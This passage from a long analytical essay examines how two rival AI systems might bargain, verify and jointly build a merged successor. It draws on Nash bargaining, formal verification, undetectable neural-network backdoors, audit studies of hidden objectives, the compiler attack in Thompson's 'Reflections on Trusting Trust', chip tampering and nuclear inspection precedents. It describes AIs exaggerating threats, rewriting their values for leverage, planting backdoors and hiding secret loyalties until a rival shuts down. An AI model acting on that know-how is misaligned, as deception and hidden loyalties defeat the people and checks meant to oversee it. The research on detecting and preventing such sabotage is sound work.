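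*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), a later version of the work, suggests that contracts could attract both sides by openly settling bets, as long as the parties remain willing to uphold the contract afterward. The loser of a bet has an obvious reason to back out. A completed merger solves this problem because the loser has already handed over its resources.

This makes the specification much longer, because it has to include both parents' beliefs in enough detail to assign probabilities to anything the successor might observe. The theorem also doesn't cover parents that have different evidence. If B has seen something that A hasn't, A might give up some of its weight in exchange for the information. Critch left the terms of such trades to future work.

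### Choosing among acceptable deals

In the paperclip example, any r between 0.5 and 0.7 gives both parents more than they would expect from war. A wants 0.7 and B wants 0.5, so they need some way to choose. The best-known proposal comes from the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, measured each side's gain from the payoff it would get with no deal, and argued that rational bargainers would choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains:

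(A's payoff − A's no-deal payoff) × (B's payoff − B's no-deal payoff).

He derived this from four conditions. There must be no other deal that both sides prefer. If the situation is symmetric, both sides gain equally. If the bargainers would choose a deal from a set of options, they also choose it from any subset that contains it. The choice also can't depend on the units of anyone's utility function, which removes the problem with Harsanyi's weights. If A multiplies its utilities by 10, every product grows tenfold, so the best deal stays the same.

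For the paperclips and staples, the product is (0.96r − 0.48) × (0.90(1 − r) − 0.27), which is highest at r = 0.6, the lottery in the table. Nash noted that a fair bargain could use a "probability method" to decide who gains. In the earlier example of the two countries, Nash's solution splits the surplus equally, as an enforceable die roll would on average.

*Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) shows that replacing Nash's condition of Pareto optimality with individual rationality, the requirement that nobody does worse than with no deal, doesn't change the result. So parents that accept Nash's other conditions don't need to insist on efficiency separately, because it follows once they add individual rationality, which each of them would have imposed anyway.

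Once the parents have chosen a deal, they can work backward to the weights or the lottery that will produce it. Nash's solution takes the no-deal payoffs as given, and he assumed that the bargainers know each other's preferences fully and bargain equally well. If A persuades B that A's chance of winning a war is 0.576 instead of 0.48, the solution moves from r = 0.6 to r = 0.65, and A's expected payoff rises from 0.576 to 0.624. If both exaggerate enough, no value of r will seem acceptable to both, and they will fight. Critch lists such exaggeration among the problems his framework leaves open, as well as the possibility that players misreport their beliefs.

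A could also actually change the no-deal payoffs. Suppose it builds weapons that would cut B's chance in a war from 0.27 to 0.09 without improving its own. Nash's solution is then r = 0.7, which leaves B with 0.27, the same as it would have expected from war before A armed. A gains under this rule by becoming more dangerous, and there is no generally accepted way to separate hard bargaining from extortion. No-deal payoffs can also shift after work on the successor has begun, which would give one side an excuse to reopen the terms.

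### AIs without a utility function

All of this assumes that each parent has a utility function it can write down. An AI that is a neural network may have goals only in a form that even it can't state. The parents would then have no utilities to put into a weighted sum and no payoffs to use in Nash's formula.

Dai has given two replies to this objection. First, he argued that AIs that keep improving themselves will probably end up with explicit, stable values, because such values are harder to corrupt and make it easier to coordinate with others. Second, he argued that AIs without utility functions could still negotiate and jointly build successors whose values compromise between their own. He compared this loosely to two people raising a child together, but expected AIs to do it much more easily and with far fewer resources.

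He also suggested that neural networks could do this by isolating the parts that encode their values and optimizing for a weighted average of the outputs, without translating those values into a formula. The parents would probably still need some understanding of those parts to agree on the weights. If some AIs' values were too entangled with the rest of the network to isolate, he thought AIs with separable values might outcompete them by merging.

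These replies make it plausible that such AIs could merge, but without much of the precision that made the idea attractive. Parents that can't state their utility functions can't calculate whether a compromise is better than war. They would have to judge by examples of what the successor might do, and it could later face situations that none of the examples covered. It would also be harder to check that the successor has the compromise values.

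The AIs could also agree on a procedure for making decisions instead of a set of goals. When two people share a cake, one can cut and the other choose, and neither needs to know the other's utility function. But this works because both people are present to protect their own interests. After a merger the original AIs no longer exist, so the successor would have to contain something that reliably represented each one's interests.

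AIs might also change their values to get a better deal. An AI might claim that it will be furious unless it gets most of what is being divided, and then rewrite itself to make the claim true. Even a perfect inspection of its current values would not reveal the change. Dai answered that the parents could base the deal on each other's original values, reconstructed from records of how each AI was trained. A critic doubted that this would work between equals, since an AI can put as much intelligence into hiding its values as its rival puts into finding them.

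Dai's argument also led him to worry about AIs with simple goals, such as making paperclips. They would probably find it easiest to write their goals down and merge, which would give them an advantage over AIs with more complicated values, including any that shared human values.

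## Checking that the successor has the agreed goals

Once the parents have agreed on the successor's goals, each needs evidence that the successor will have them. Dai claims that this is easier to check while an AI is being built than in one that already exists. The claim covers both whether a particular program controls the machine and its resources and whether that program has the agreed goals.

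Watching the construction helps a great deal with the first question, but how much it helps with the second depends on what kind of program the successor is. The parents can prove some important things about readable code with a precise specification, but nobody can yet prove that a neural network learned the right goals in training. Building the network together would still prevent some tricks that no inspection of the finished network could reveal.

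### Checking an AI that already exists

Methods for checking existing AIs have improved since Dai made his claim. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic method that lets a company commit to an AI model and then prove that each response came from that model. A could in principle use this to show B which model had answered B's questions. But B cares about what controls A's factories and weapons, and A could answer every question with a friendly model while a different one controls everything else.

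An older method lets B check code that A wants to keep secret. *Verification Across Intellectual Property Boundaries* (Chaki, 2016) describes it for a supplier and a customer, but it would work the same way between rivals. B puts a sealed computer on A's site, and A feeds it the source code. The computer checks the code, compiles it into a runnable program, and signs both the verdict and the program. A can read or block anything that leaves the site but can't forge the signature. Under common cryptographic assumptions, the verdict and the program almost certainly come from the same source code, and B learns nothing else about that code.

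B then knows that a certain program passed the check, but not that A runs it. B also has to trust that A never broke the seal. So Dai seems to have been right about the first question, which B can settle in a merger by watching the new machine being built.

### A successor written as readable code

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. The parents would need the program, a specification of what it should do, and a formal description of the machine that runs it. Someone would then write a proof that the program meets the specification, and a small piece of software called a proof checker would check every step.

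The program from the construction service only has to check which players transferred their resources, so the parents could test it on all four possible cases. A real successor would face far too many situations to test them all, but a proof would cover every situation that fits the formal description.

Until recently, such proofs took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries in a project that took a few weeks. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs built from these libraries and show that any input under 64 MB leads to a normal exit, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The proofs assume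 a single-threaded program in a simplified description of a Linux machine with a RISC-V processor. The libraries may still have other bugs.

Proving that a program doesn't crash is much easier than proving that it has the agreed goals. Claude also proved a more demanding property than not crashing. OpenNET reported in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that Claude showed the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a data compression format, meets the format's published standard. That was possible because a precise standard already existed, but the parents would have to write one for the successor's goals.

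A proof can also fail because something it relies on is wrong. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents verified the kernel of xv6, a small operating system. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code, and the proof, which also covers software running on top of it, has about 1.6 million. The proof checker checks those lines, so nobody has to read them. But the project found a bug in the formal description of the processor, as well as 11 bugs in xv6. A rival that knew of a bug in the processor description could write a program that was safe on the described processor but unsafe on the real one.

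### When the specification is wrong

A proof that the successor meets its specification doesn't show that the specification expresses what both parents meant. Suppose the specification requires the successor to cooperate only after both parents have transferred their resources, and defines "B has transferred" as "B has sent a message confirming the transfer". Even if the parents proved that the successor meets this requirement, B could cheat by sending the message and keeping its resources.

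*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example of a subtler failure. Someone gave an AI the false statement that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45), and asked it to write the statement in formal language. The AI's version made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the formal version of the false statement was provable.

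A could hide the same flaw in an agreement. Suppose one parent wants paperclips and the other wants staples, and a clause protects B "whenever at least 60% of the universe is paperclips and at least 60% is staples". That condition can never hold, so it is easy to prove that the successor obeys the clause, but the proof gives B no protection.

Such errors are common even when nobody is trying to cheat. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which an AI agent wrote formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements. The proof software accepted 89.5% of them as well formed, but only 60.5% matched the original meaning. In another study, AI judges missed a quarter of the failures in AI-written specifications.

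Unlike the people in these studies, each parent has a strong reason to look for loopholes that favor the other. The parents could also demand an example that satisfies every assumption, which would have exposed both the 3^x statement and the 60% clause. Or each parent could write its own list of requirements, and the successor would have to meet both. If the lists conflicted, no program could satisfy both, and the parents would find out before handing anything over. None of this helps with a mistake that both parents make.

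The goals are probably the hardest part to specify. The parents could prove that the successor always picks the option with the highest weighted sum of their utilities, given its predictions. But they would also need to know that its predictions are accurate and that the things it counts as paperclips really are paperclips. If it recognizes paperclips with a neural network, the proof covers only the code around the network.

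Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, compares software to a car, whose engine has a well-defined job but whose seats can't be judged by a formula. He recommends that people say which properties they have verified instead of calling software "verified". For a successor, the provable properties might include the weights, the lottery that draws them, and the fallback if one parent doesn't transfer, which would already settle a lot of what the parents might fight over. But there may be no formula for whether the successor understands "staples" as B does.

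### A successor that learns its goals

A neural network's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training can give the successor the wrong goals by accident, or a dishonest parent can sabotage it deliberately. Cryptographers have proved that, under certain conditions, whoever trains a network can plant a backdoor that no feasible inspection will find.

The first theorem of this kind came from Goldwasser and co-authors in 2022. With their backdoor, whoever knows a secret can slightly change an input and thereby change the network's output. They defined "undetectable" in two ways, which *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) sets out:

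- In the black-box setting, an inspector can only give the model inputs and look at its outputs. Goldwasser and co-authors showed how to backdoor any class of model in this setting, using digital signatures. Roughly, the backdoor opens only for inputs that carry a valid signature, and nobody can produce one without the secret key, so testing never sets it off.
- In the white-box setting, the inspector also sees every weight and all the training data. Here the proof covers only some simple networks with one hidden layer.

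The black-box result assumes only that one-way functions exist. These are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. The white-box result needs the stronger assumption that a specific mathematical problem is too hard to solve efficiently.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that a trainer can plant a backdoor in a network with many layers that can't be detected even by inspecting all the weights. The trainer knows a secret pattern that can be added to any input to produce a different input that the network treats as almost the same. This wouldn't switch the successor's goals, but A could use it to hide things from the successor, for example by altering its camera images.

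The theorem covers networks whose first layer uses fixed random weights to compress n input numbers into m. The inputs must be whole numbers within some range, and the later layers can't stretch or shrink differences too much. If β measures how much they distort distances, then, leaving out constants and logarithms:

- an inspector's advantage over guessing is at most √(m/n), and
- the trainer can find inputs that the network confuses 2^(n/m) / (√(nm) × β) times more closely than anyone without the secret can.

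If n is 10,000 and m is 100, the first number is 0.1. The best possible inspector will then classify a network correctly at most 55% of the time, if the network is equally likely to be honest or backdoored. The second number is about 10^27 divided by β.

Unlimited computing power wouldn't help the inspector tell a dishonestly trained network from an honestly trained one. The inspector could find a pair of inputs that the network confuses, but honestly trained networks have such pairs too. The dishonest trainer's only advantage is knowing how to find them.

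This seems to me the wrong kind of problem for an inspector and the right kind for joint construction.

Honest and dishonest training differ only in how the trainer generates the first layer's random numbers. A parent who is present during training can control this step, even though a later inspector can't tell how it was done. The parents could prevent A from planting a pattern by generating the layer from two secret numbers, one from each parent, as in the source-swapping lottery. Under the theorem's assumptions, A can't feasibly find a pattern afterward either. So for this type of backdoor, Dai's claim holds for neural networks too.

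The parents would also have to worry about the training data. In 2025, Cloud and co-authors reported an effect called subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as liking owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers came to like owls, even though the researchers had filtered out anything that referred to the trait. The same happened with harmful traits. B could therefore read every line of training data that A supplied, find only numbers, and still end up with a successor that leans toward A.

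The effect disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. This suggests that the parents could protect themselves by finalizing all the training data before drawing the successor's random starting weights, though the experiments didn't test this. A would then have no chance to prepare a matching teacher. Training would take more compute, because the parents couldn't start from a network that one of them had already trained.

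### What audits can find

If the parents can't prove that a network has the right goals, they can still investigate it. Marks and co-authors tested this kind of investigation in a blind experiment in 2025. They taught a language model about flaws in reward models, the systems that score an AI's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. It went on to exploit others that it had only been told about. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective or how it had acquired it. Three found the objective. The fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not.

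This is encouraging for joint construction, since both parents would have the weights and the data, but the result comes from a single model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some had secret geopolitical loyalties, similar to what a dishonest parent might plant. The researchers trained half the models on documents describing the behavior and half on conversations demonstrating it. They then trained all of them not to confess, using a milder method for half and a stronger one for the rest.

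An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which had a second AI write many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0%. With that tool, the investigator succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents. The tool helped much less on models trained on conversations, and very little when those models had also gone through the stronger training against confessing.

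A dishonest parent would choose the methods that are hardest to detect, so the lowest success rates matter more than the average. Ten guesses is also generous. Since every model had something to hide, the results don't show how often the investigator would accuse an honest one. On the other hand, Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model now available, and none of the tools searched the training data.

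How reliable an audit must be depends on how much a parent could gain by cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma from the construction service, A gets 3 from an honest merger and 1 if there is no deal. Suppose an undetected backdoor would get A 5, and B walks away if it finds one, leaving A with 1. If the audit catches a backdoor with probability c, cheating gets A an average of 5(1 − c) + c = 5 − 4c. That is less than 3 when c is above 0.5, so even a mediocre audit would deter A. If the backdoor were worth 20 to A, c would have to be above 17/19, or about 0.89. A merger that hands over everything the parents own is probably closer to the second case.

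In *AuditBench*, tools for reading a network's internals raised the investigator's success rate only from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models trained on documents with the milder training, and they made almost no difference on those trained on conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could bring up useful evidence without helping the investigator, which sometimes used the tool too little or couldn't separate the evidence from noise.

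Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, has moved away from trying to understand their mechanisms fully (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). It now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as catching bad behavior as it happens and finding its cause afterward. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith). Anthropic already uses tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be its main defense.

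These methods are most useful to someone who can still intervene. The parents will have shut down, so they need to be confident beforehand that nothing is wrong. That requires something much closer to full understanding, which both teams have stopped making their main aim. Reading the reasoning that the successor writes out can't replace that understanding because, as Lindsey notes, recent models can do more of their thinking without putting it into words.

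### When one parent is the better engineer

With readable code, a gap in skill between A and B matters less than one might expect. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that a proof checker rejects an invalid proof no matter who wrote it, and that the checker is small enough to verify. A computer can check even a proof that is far too long for anyone to read, such as Claude's 13-million-line proof in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). If A is the better engineer, B can leave the proof to A, because B needs only a checker it trusts and a specification it understands.

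B could also test its checker. *Keel* (2026) describes a checker for programs that arrive with their own proofs. It proves that the checker accepts only valid steps, but this proof assumes that the compiler and the computer's memory behave as described. *Keel* therefore also tests the checker on about 64 million deliberately altered proofs, and the checker never crashed. The same tests exposed failures in an older checker, some of which could halt the whole machine under certain settings.

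A, the better engineer, still has an advantage if it writes the specification. It might draft one so long and intricate that only A can see a flaw in it. B's best defense is to refuse anything it can't understand, or to write the specification itself and have A build a successor that satisfies it. A loses the gains from merging if B refuses, so it has a reason to make the successor simple enough for B to check.

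B is in a much weaker position with a learned successor, because B has to search all of it for something A could have hidden anywhere. B can insist that they draw the random numbers together, since this takes little skill. B could also insist on supplying the training data, but if B is the worse engineer, the successor may then be less capable, and both parents would lose some of the merger surplus.

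The successor may be smarter than either parent, which makes tests of a learned successor less reliable. It doesn't weaken a proof about readable code, because the proof covers every situation in the formal description, however clever the program is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) warns that a model able to recognize a test may understate its abilities or conceal bad intentions. A successor secretly loyal to A would have a strong reason to behave well until B had shut down.

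The parents could build another AI to examine the successor, but then they would have to check that AI too. Casper and Mindermann describe a similar problem for AI developers, who increasingly use AI to oversee AI and may struggle to verify the oversight.

### What a parent can check without its rival's help

B can do many of these checks on its own computers once A has given it the necessary files. Others work only if A takes part.

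| Check | What B needs from A |
|---|---|
| Look for loopholes in the specification | Nothing beyond the draft |
| Check a proof about the successor's code | The code and the proof |
| Test or audit a learned successor | A copy of the weights, and preferably the training data |
| Repeat the training and compare the results | The data, the training code and the random numbers, with training set up to be exactly repeatable |
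| Draw the random numbers fairly | A's participation at the time |
| Check a component that A wants to keep secret | A's agreement to host a sealed computer and leave the seal intact |
| Confirm that the finished machine runs the program B checked | Access to the whole construction |

If A withholds a file, B can treat that as a failed check and withdraw. B can't recover as easily from missing a step that happens only once. For example, if A draws the random numbers alone, B may never know from the finished network whether A cheated, and the parents would have to restart the training.

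## Building on tools and hardware that neither side trusts

Once A and B have agreed on the successor's code and proved everything they wanted to prove about it, they still have to turn it into a running machine. A compiler translates the code into instructions for a processor, a factory makes the processor, and sensors show each parent what the other is doing. If the successor is a neural network, a training cluster also has to compute its weights. If A supplies any of these, it could alter the successor without changing the agreed code, or feed false readings to B's inspectors.

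B could insist on supplying everything itself, but then A would have the same worry. The best defenses arrange the work so that each parent has to trust only its own part.

### A compiler that hides its own sabotage

Reading the successor's source code doesn't protect B from a bad compiler, and neither does reading the compiler's source code. The computer scientist Ken Thompson explained why in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Compilers are programs too, and programmers usually compile a new version of a compiler with the old one. Thompson's example was a backdoor in the login program of the Unix operating system. In a merger, the attack would go like this:

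1. A alters a compiler so that it adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the successor.
2. A adds a second alteration, which takes effect when the compiler compiles its own source code and copies both alterations into the result.
3. A compiles this compiler once, then deletes both alterations from the source code.

The compiler's source code is now clean, but the runnable compiler is still sabotaged. If B uses it to recompile the clean source, B gets another sabotaged compiler. The machine then has a backdoor even though every proof about the successor's source code is correct.

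David A. Wheeler developed a defense called diverse double-compiling, which uses a second, unrelated compiler. Call the suspect compiler C, its source code S, and the second compiler T:

1. B compiles S with T. The result, X, should do the same things as C, though its instructions will differ because T translates differently.
2. B compiles S again, this time with X, to get Y.
3. B compares Y with C bit by bit.

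If C is honest and compiling S with C produces C, then Y and C should be identical. If they are, C is a faithful translation of S unless T hides a matching alteration. T can therefore have bugs or even different backdoors. B can write T itself, and it can be slow and crude because B needs it only for this test. A can run the same test with its own compiler, so both parents can come to trust C without trusting each other's tools. They still have to read S, since the test can't reveal a backdoor written openly in S.

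The comparison works only if compiling the same code twice gives the same result. Often it doesn't, because build tools insert the date or process files in a varying order. A reproducible build removes such differences. Each parent can then build the successor on its own computers, and the two can compare hashes, which are short strings that change if any bit of the file changes. A would have to sabotage B's tools as well as its own to get a backdoor past this check.

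The parents also have to prevent last-minute changes to the agreed code. At its strictest level, *Source*, part of the SLSA guidelines for protecting software supply chains, requires two trusted people to approve every change to a protected version of the code, including any made during the review. Each parent could act as one of the two approvers. SLSA lets an organization exempt trusted automated tools, but rivals would be wise to exempt none.

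If the successor is a neural network, training plays much the same role as a compiler, and each parent could repeat it on its own cluster. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a method in which several providers run the same computation and a referee settles disputes. The method needs only one honest provider, and each parent can trust itself to be that provider. Two rivals have no referee, but they could save a hash of their results after every training step and use binary search to find the first step where they differ. For a million steps, this takes about 20 comparisons. They would then have to settle only that step, perhaps by running it on a small computer that both had inspected. Cryptographic proofs could show that the training was done correctly without anyone repeating it or trusting the hardware, but producing them takes a lot of computation.

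Thompson's trick can also work in a chip's built-in software. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that this software may itself report whether it is genuine, so a malicious version could falsely report that it is. They suggest opening the chip and scanning the memory that holds the software.

### Opening some of the machines

Opening a chip to scan it usually destroys it, so B can't fully examine the one that the successor will run on. *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, by MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes a way around this. The host presents several supposedly identical units, and the inspectors randomly choose one to use and at least one more to take apart in their own laboratory. The host doesn't know beforehand which units they will choose, so it can't tamper only with the one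 they will use.

Suppose A makes ten units and tampers with one. If B opens five, it has a 5/10 chance of finding the bad one. If A tampers with two, B misses both with probability 5/10 × 4/9 = 2/9, so it catches A with probability 7/9. The last column of the table assumes that B then picks one of the five unopened units at random and installs it.

| Units A tampered with | B finds at least one | B finds none and installs a bad one |
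|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.996 | 0.004 |

If A cheats, it does best by tampering with only one unit. Whether cheating is worth the risk depends on the payoffs. In the audit example, A gets 3 from a merger without a working backdoor, 1 if B catches it and walks away, and 20 from a working backdoor. If B opens five of the ten units and installs one of the others, A expects 0.1 × 20 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.7 from cheating, so it cheats. If B opens nine units and installs the tenth, A expects 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9, so it doesn't. The chance that B installs the bad unit is still one in ten, but A is now certain to be caught otherwise. If A makes n units and B opens all but one, with the other two payoffs unchanged, A gains by cheating only if the backdoor is worth more than 2n + 1.

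The odds are worse if B has to use every unit it doesn't open. One bad unit among ten would then get through half the time. A large successor might need thousands of chips, and the parents should design it so that a few bad ones can't give an attacker control of it. An attack would then need many bad chips, and inspecting a modest sample would probably find at least one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses similar arithmetic for records of a data center's activity. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one, however many records there are.

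All these figures assume that B recognizes tampering when it sees it. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) found in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that some altered chips look unaltered under an electron microscope, so the odds in the table are a best case. B must also compare the chip with its layout, compare the layout with the agreed design, and check that the design has no backdoors. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, but Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could work faster by stripping several copies of a chip down to different layers and scanning them at the same time.

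MacArthur and colleagues warn that random selection is not a complete solution. It lets B do the slow work in its own laboratory, but B must also be sure that nobody alters or swaps either unit after the selection, which is especially hard when the unit in use is in a building that A controls.

### Secrets that neither parent can know

NIST, the US standards agency, warns that tampering with the random numbers used for sampling can distort an inspection, and it offers a public source of random numbers as a remedy. The parents may not trust any public source, but they can generate their own random numbers by combining sealed secret numbers, as in the source-swapping lottery.

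The parent that reveals second still learns the result before the other does. If A learned that B was about to open the bad unit, A could claim a technical fault and ask for a new draw. To prevent this, the parents could agree beforehand to treat a refusal to reveal as proof of cheating.

Sometimes the parents need a secret that neither of them ever learns. For example, some systems for cryptographic proofs depend on public numbers made from a secret, and anyone who knows the secret can forge proofs. A setup ceremony creates the public numbers without letting any one participant learn the secret. In simplified form, with a public number g and a large prime p:

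1. A picks a secret number a and publishes the remainder when g^a is divided by p.
2. B picks a secret number b, raises A's published number to the power b, and publishes the remainder after dividing by p. This is the remainder of g^(ab).
3. A deletes a, and B deletes b.

If g = 5, p = 23, a = 6 and b = 15, A publishes 8 and B publishes 2. The secret behind the final number is 6 × 15 = 90. Anyone could crack an example this small, but when the numbers are hundreds of digits long, no known method can recover the secret on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. In real ceremonies, participants publish more numbers, and each must prove that it built on the previous ones.

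A can't work out ab without b, so if B deletes b, B knows that the secret is safe whatever A does. The same holds with any number of participants, as long as one of them is honest. Six people in different places held a ceremony of this kind for the cryptocurrency Zcash in 2016, and everyone else had to trust that at least one of them was honest. A merging parent takes part itself, so it doesn't have to rely on another participant's honesty.

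The successor will also need secret keys to prove that its orders are genuine. If A knew them, a surviving copy of A could give orders in the successor's name. To prevent this, each parent could supply half of the random input for generating the keys, and the successor's machine would combine the halves internally. This protects the keys only if the machine doesn't leak them, so B still has to inspect the hardware.

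### What nuclear inspectors learned

Nuclear arms control is the closest tested precedent for building equipment that two wary parties must both trust. Inspectors may want to confirm that a sealed container holds plutonium from a warhead, but a full measurement could reveal how the warhead works. A device called an information barrier takes the measurement and shows only whether the object passed. The inspectors must trust that its result is correct, and the host country must trust that it leaks no secrets.

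MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) observe in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* that both sides will usually want to be the last to examine the measuring device. They propose that the two sides design it together and that the host then approve several copies. The inspectors randomly pick one copy to use and take at least one other home to examine. The host has approved whichever copy they use, and the inspectors have examined one that should be identical. The parent AIs could adopt this procedure almost unchanged. But the proposal assumes that both sides want the agreement to work. It also relies partly on the host knowing that it will be the inspector next time, whereas a merger happens only once.

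The United Kingdom and Norway started building an information barrier together in 2007. *The United Kingdom–Norway Initiative* (2010) describes the early work. They agreed on one design, and each country built a prototype. A detector measured gamma rays from a sealed container. The electronics showed a green light if the declared material was there and a red light if it wasn't, then deleted the data. The device used standard commercial parts, and inspectors could ask the host to replace a module so they could examine the original.

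In June 2009 they tested the barrier in Norway by pretending to dismantle a nuclear bomb. Norway played the nuclear power, the UK played the inspector, and radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. The barrier worked all four times, and the inspectors were highly confident that the declared objects had gone through the declared process. But the host had supplied all the equipment used inside the facility, and the teams only pretended to authenticate it. Some seals peeled off the painted walls. At times the inspectors outnumbered their escorts and could have taken measurements unsupervised.

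In a second exercise, held in the UK in 2010, the host was told to put security first. According to *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the host withheld the building plans and wouldn't discuss how the container was made. The inspectors couldn't tell how someone might smuggle material out, and they weren't sure whether the host could fool the detector.

The countries later tested the barrier on real plutonium. They also wrote its software twice to see which version would be easier to authenticate. One version was in Ada, a language that needs a compiler, and the other was in assembly code, which is much closer to the processor's instructions. By 2015 the barrier could identify weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but it was still a research tool. The two countries concluded that authenticating equipment to both sides' satisfaction and then guarding it was complex and slow.

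They also left what they called the initialisation problem unsolved. The barrier could confirm that a container held the right material, but not that the object inside was the declared weapon. Joint construction has an advantage because both parents would see the successor's machine from the start, whereas the warhead would exist before the inspectors arrived. The problem comes back whenever one parent brings a finished part, such as a chip.

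The UK and Norway are also allies, so their success is weak evidence of how enemies would manage. Even allies can struggle. *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a US-UK exercise in 2010 and 2011 in which confusion and friction soon weakened the participants' confidence.

Secrecy might be a smaller obstacle for merging AIs, since both plan to give everything they know to the successor. But if the merger collapsed before the handover, B would keep whatever it had learned about A's weapons, so A would still have reason to restrict B's inspectors.

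### Hardware for AI agreements

Researchers have begun to adapt these ideas to AI, mainly so that rival countries could check each other's data centers. Many processors already include a secure enclave, an area that runs code out of reach of the computer's owner. The enclave signs a report of what it loaded, using secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) notes that if those numbers leak, there is no longer a basis for trusting the chip. Both parents would therefore have to trust the manufacturer, so the enclave wouldn't help B if A made the chip. Enclaves can also leak secrets through their timing and power use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that enclaves on AI chips need more research before governments could rely on them to check each other.

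*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a tamper-proof enclosure and an extra processor to each AI chip. The processor would check how the chip was used and could enforce rules set by the chip's owner or by a group of states. Two merging AIs could require both their keys to change the rules, then destroy the keys when they shut down. This would prevent either from loosening the rules later, but would also prevent anyone from correcting a mistake in them.

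A tamper-proof chip would stop an attacker from altering it, while a tamper-evident chip only shows that someone has. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon be able to guarantee detection of tampering by a very capable adversary, and so assumes that cameras, sensors or guards will watch the chips. Similarly, the treaty proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would initially give inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips.

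Cankaya and colleagues designed a device that would monitor all traffic in and out of a data center without a chip that both sides trust. Nobody has built it yet. If A owned the data center, the device would send B a hash of each piece of data but not the data itself. A simple optical part with no processor would split the light in the fiber and give A a copy of everything B receives. A could then recompute the hashes and confirm that B was getting nothing else. Later, B could pick hashes at random and have A submit the original data to a secure facility for checking. Each side would rely only on processors it trusts and on optical parts that both can inspect.

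The parents could apply the same principle to the successor by running it on two sets of processors, one made by each parent, and letting it act only when the outputs match. A backdoor in A's processors alone could stop the successor from acting but couldn't control its actions. The part that compares the outputs would have to be simple enough for both parents to inspect, and the successor would need twice the hardware.

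Treaty monitoring has an advantage that a merger lacks. As Cankaya points out, a country that cheats secretly is exposed if it fails to hide its cheating even once. But a backdoor in the successor has to stay hidden only until B shuts down.

Estimates vary on how soon rivals could have such hardware. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) suggests that countries could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme it describes would combine special-purpose monitoring hardware with a data center that both sides had checked. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more cautious about such a data center, because any of the many companies that supply its chips could add a backdoor. It says that what would satisfy both sides is unclear and that the work could take years. Baker and colleagues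 found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but many of the technologies involved don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attacks. Very capable AIs might develop them faster, but they would probably also get better at hiding backdoors.

Open-source processors are easier to inspect than the best AI chips but far slower, which may rule them out for a large neural network. They could still run the small program that checks whether both parents have transferred their resources and that draws the successor's weights.

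## Hold-up while the successor is being built

Checking each other's work takes a lot of resources. A parent might make ten chips so that its rival can destroy nine, or let the rival's inspectors into its data centers, long before there is a successor to benefit from. Most of this is wasted if the merger falls through, so the rival can demand better terms by threatening to leave. This kind of hold-up can stop a merger that would benefit both parents, even if neither hides anything or plans an attack.

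### A printing press that is costly to move

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, use a printing press to explain hold-up. The owner installs the press for a newspaper publisher, who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. The press costs $4,000 a day to pay off and $1,500 a day to run, so the owner just breaks even.

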